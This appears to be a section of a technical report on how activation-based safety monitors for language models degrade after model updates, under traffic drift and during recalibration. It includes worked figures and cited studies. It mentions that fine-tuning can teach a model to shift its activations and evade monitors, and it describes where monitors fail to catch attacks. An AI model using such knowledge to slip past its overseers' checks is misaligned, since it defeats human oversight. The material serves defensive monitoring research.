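A monitor's means, covariances and directions are specific to one set of model weights. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained linear probes on two models, froze the probes, and tested them after twelve kinds of model update. After quantisation, which stores the weights with fewer bits, the AUROC fell by 0.05 or more in only 1–3% of cases. It fell that much in 43% of cases after fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains a small add-on to the weights, and in 54% when the same kind of fine-tuning started from a quantised model.

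AUROC understated how much detection worsened at the low false-positive rates where monitors operate. On a new model, the median AUROC of probes that recognise high-stakes requests fell by only 0.014, but the share of cases they caught at a 1% false-positive rate fell by 12 percentage points. Even the 12-point drop assumes that the threshold is reset for the new model. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) describes tests by Tsatsos in which probes still ranked inputs well enough to seem reusable on later models. However, on models produced by distillation, in which one model learns from another's outputs, probes kept at their old threshold flagged more harmless prompts that sounded harmful.

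An unsupervised distance may be even more sensitive, because small changes add up across coordinates. If an update shifts each of 4,096 independent coordinates by 0.1 standard deviations, it adds 41 to a squared distance whose standard deviation is about 90. That is enough to raise a 5% false-positive rate to about 12%, and a shift of 0.2 standard deviations raises it to about 56%. Checking the coordinates one at a time would not reveal the problem. The effect would be smaller if the coordinates were correlated.

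Repair is easier when the detector needs no labels. The operator runs the stored normal texts through the updated model, recomputes the means and covariances, and sets a new cut-off on separate texts. Supervised probes may not need new labels either. In Duan's tests, realigning the new activations with the old ones repaired all 111 of the failures that needed it. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) aims to prevent such failures by representing each input as its similarity to a set of anchor texts, and reports that these probes withstand fine-tuning and quantisation better than standard ones.

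Refitting a monitor does not help against a model that has learned to evade it. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* cites evidence that fine-tuning can teach a model to alter its activations along the monitored direction, and that the model can still evade monitors refitted on its clean activations.

### Drift in live traffic

Scores can also change because the traffic changes, even if the model does not. To tell which has changed, an operator can rerun a fixed set of prompts every day. A change in the scores on these prompts means that the model or the software that serves it is different, while a change only in live scores means that the traffic is different.

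The usual statistic for comparing two distributions is the largest gap between their cumulative curves,

$$\max_s \left| F_{\text{live}}(s) - F_{\text{ref}}(s) \right|.$$

It detects broad shifts but is insensitive to changes among the highest scores. If the share of traffic above a cut-off rose from 0.05% to 0.1% and nothing else changed, the gap would be only 0.0005, but the review queue would double. The operator also has to count alerts directly. With millions of scores, almost any difference is statistically significant, so the size of the difference matters more than its p-value.

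The alert rate can stay nearly steady while attacks rise sharply. If harmful requests in the opening example rose from 100 to 1,000 a day, the expected number of daily alerts would go from 50,041 to 50,407. That increase is less than 1%, or about 1.7 times the ordinary daily variation. The rise in attacks would be visible only in the confirmed cases among the reviewed alerts.

### Recalibrating on traffic that may contain attacks

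Live traffic is the most relevant material for a new cut-off, but some of it may be harmful without anyone having noticed. Suppose a share $\varepsilon$ of the calibration traffic is bad, and the operator chooses the cut-off that flags a share $\alpha$ of the whole. The false-positive rate is then

$$\text{FPR} = \frac{\alpha - \varepsilon\,\text{TPR}}{1-\varepsilon}.$$

Bad requests have a negligible effect on the cut-off when the target is 5% and one request in 10,000 is bad. The effect becomes serious when caught attacks make up a share of all traffic close to the target. With a 0.05% target, one bad request in 1,000 and a TPR of 40%, attacks use up four-fifths of the allowance, and the false-positive rate is only 0.01%. The cut-off is then too high, and the monitor misses attacks it could have flagged while keeping false positives within the target.

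Discarding every flagged request before recalibrating creates the opposite error. Suppose the monitor flags 5% of normal traffic, the operator discards those requests, and the new cut-off flags 5% of the rest. The false-positive rate on all normal traffic is now $1 - 0.95^2 = 9.75\%$. After another round it is 14.3%. Waiting a few weeks before using new traffic gives abuse reports time to arrive, so the operator can discard only the confirmed bad requests. Scoring a fixed set of carefully checked examples alongside the new traffic helps show whether the cut-off is drifting up or down.

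### Unlabelled harms and unfamiliar harmless requests

The main argument for an unsupervised score is still that it can cover harms nobody has labelled, even though Chen and colleagues' detector missed every successful attack in their adaptive jailbreak test. If every unusual request goes to a classifier trained on known harms, the classifier may clear the new attacks that the score was meant to find. Some alerts therefore have to go to a person, or to a general language model with broader instructions. The useful alerts are those that the supervised monitor did not raise, so an operator can reserve some reviews for them and count how many the reviewers confirm.

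The main objection is that harmless novelty triggers false alarms, at rates from 12% to 92% in Chen and colleagues' tests before correction with labels. They warn that an operator may respond by loosening the threshold, which also lets more unsafe cases through. A simple model shows how large this effect can be. Suppose the scores of normal, harmful and unfamiliar harmless requests are all Gaussian with the same spread, and a threshold that flags 5% of normal requests also flags 46% of harmful ones and 70% of unfamiliar harmless ones. Suppose a new product then raises unfamiliar harmless requests to 10% of traffic.

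| | Alerts per day | Harmful requests caught |
|---|---|---|
| Before the new product | 50,000 | 46% |
| After it, same cut-off | 115,000 | 46% |
| After it, cut-off raised to restore 50,000 alerts | 50,000 | 20% |

The workload is back to normal, but the monitor catches less than half as many harmful requests, and about 42,000 of the remaining alerts concern the new product. Adding the product's traffic to the reference data would address the cause but could make attacks that resemble that traffic look normal. Chen and colleagues do not recommend replacing supervised safety systems with unsupervised detectors. They warn that an operator who relies on an unsupervised detector alone, without correcting for harmless novelty, could be less safe than one who uses a well-calibrated classifier on stable traffic.
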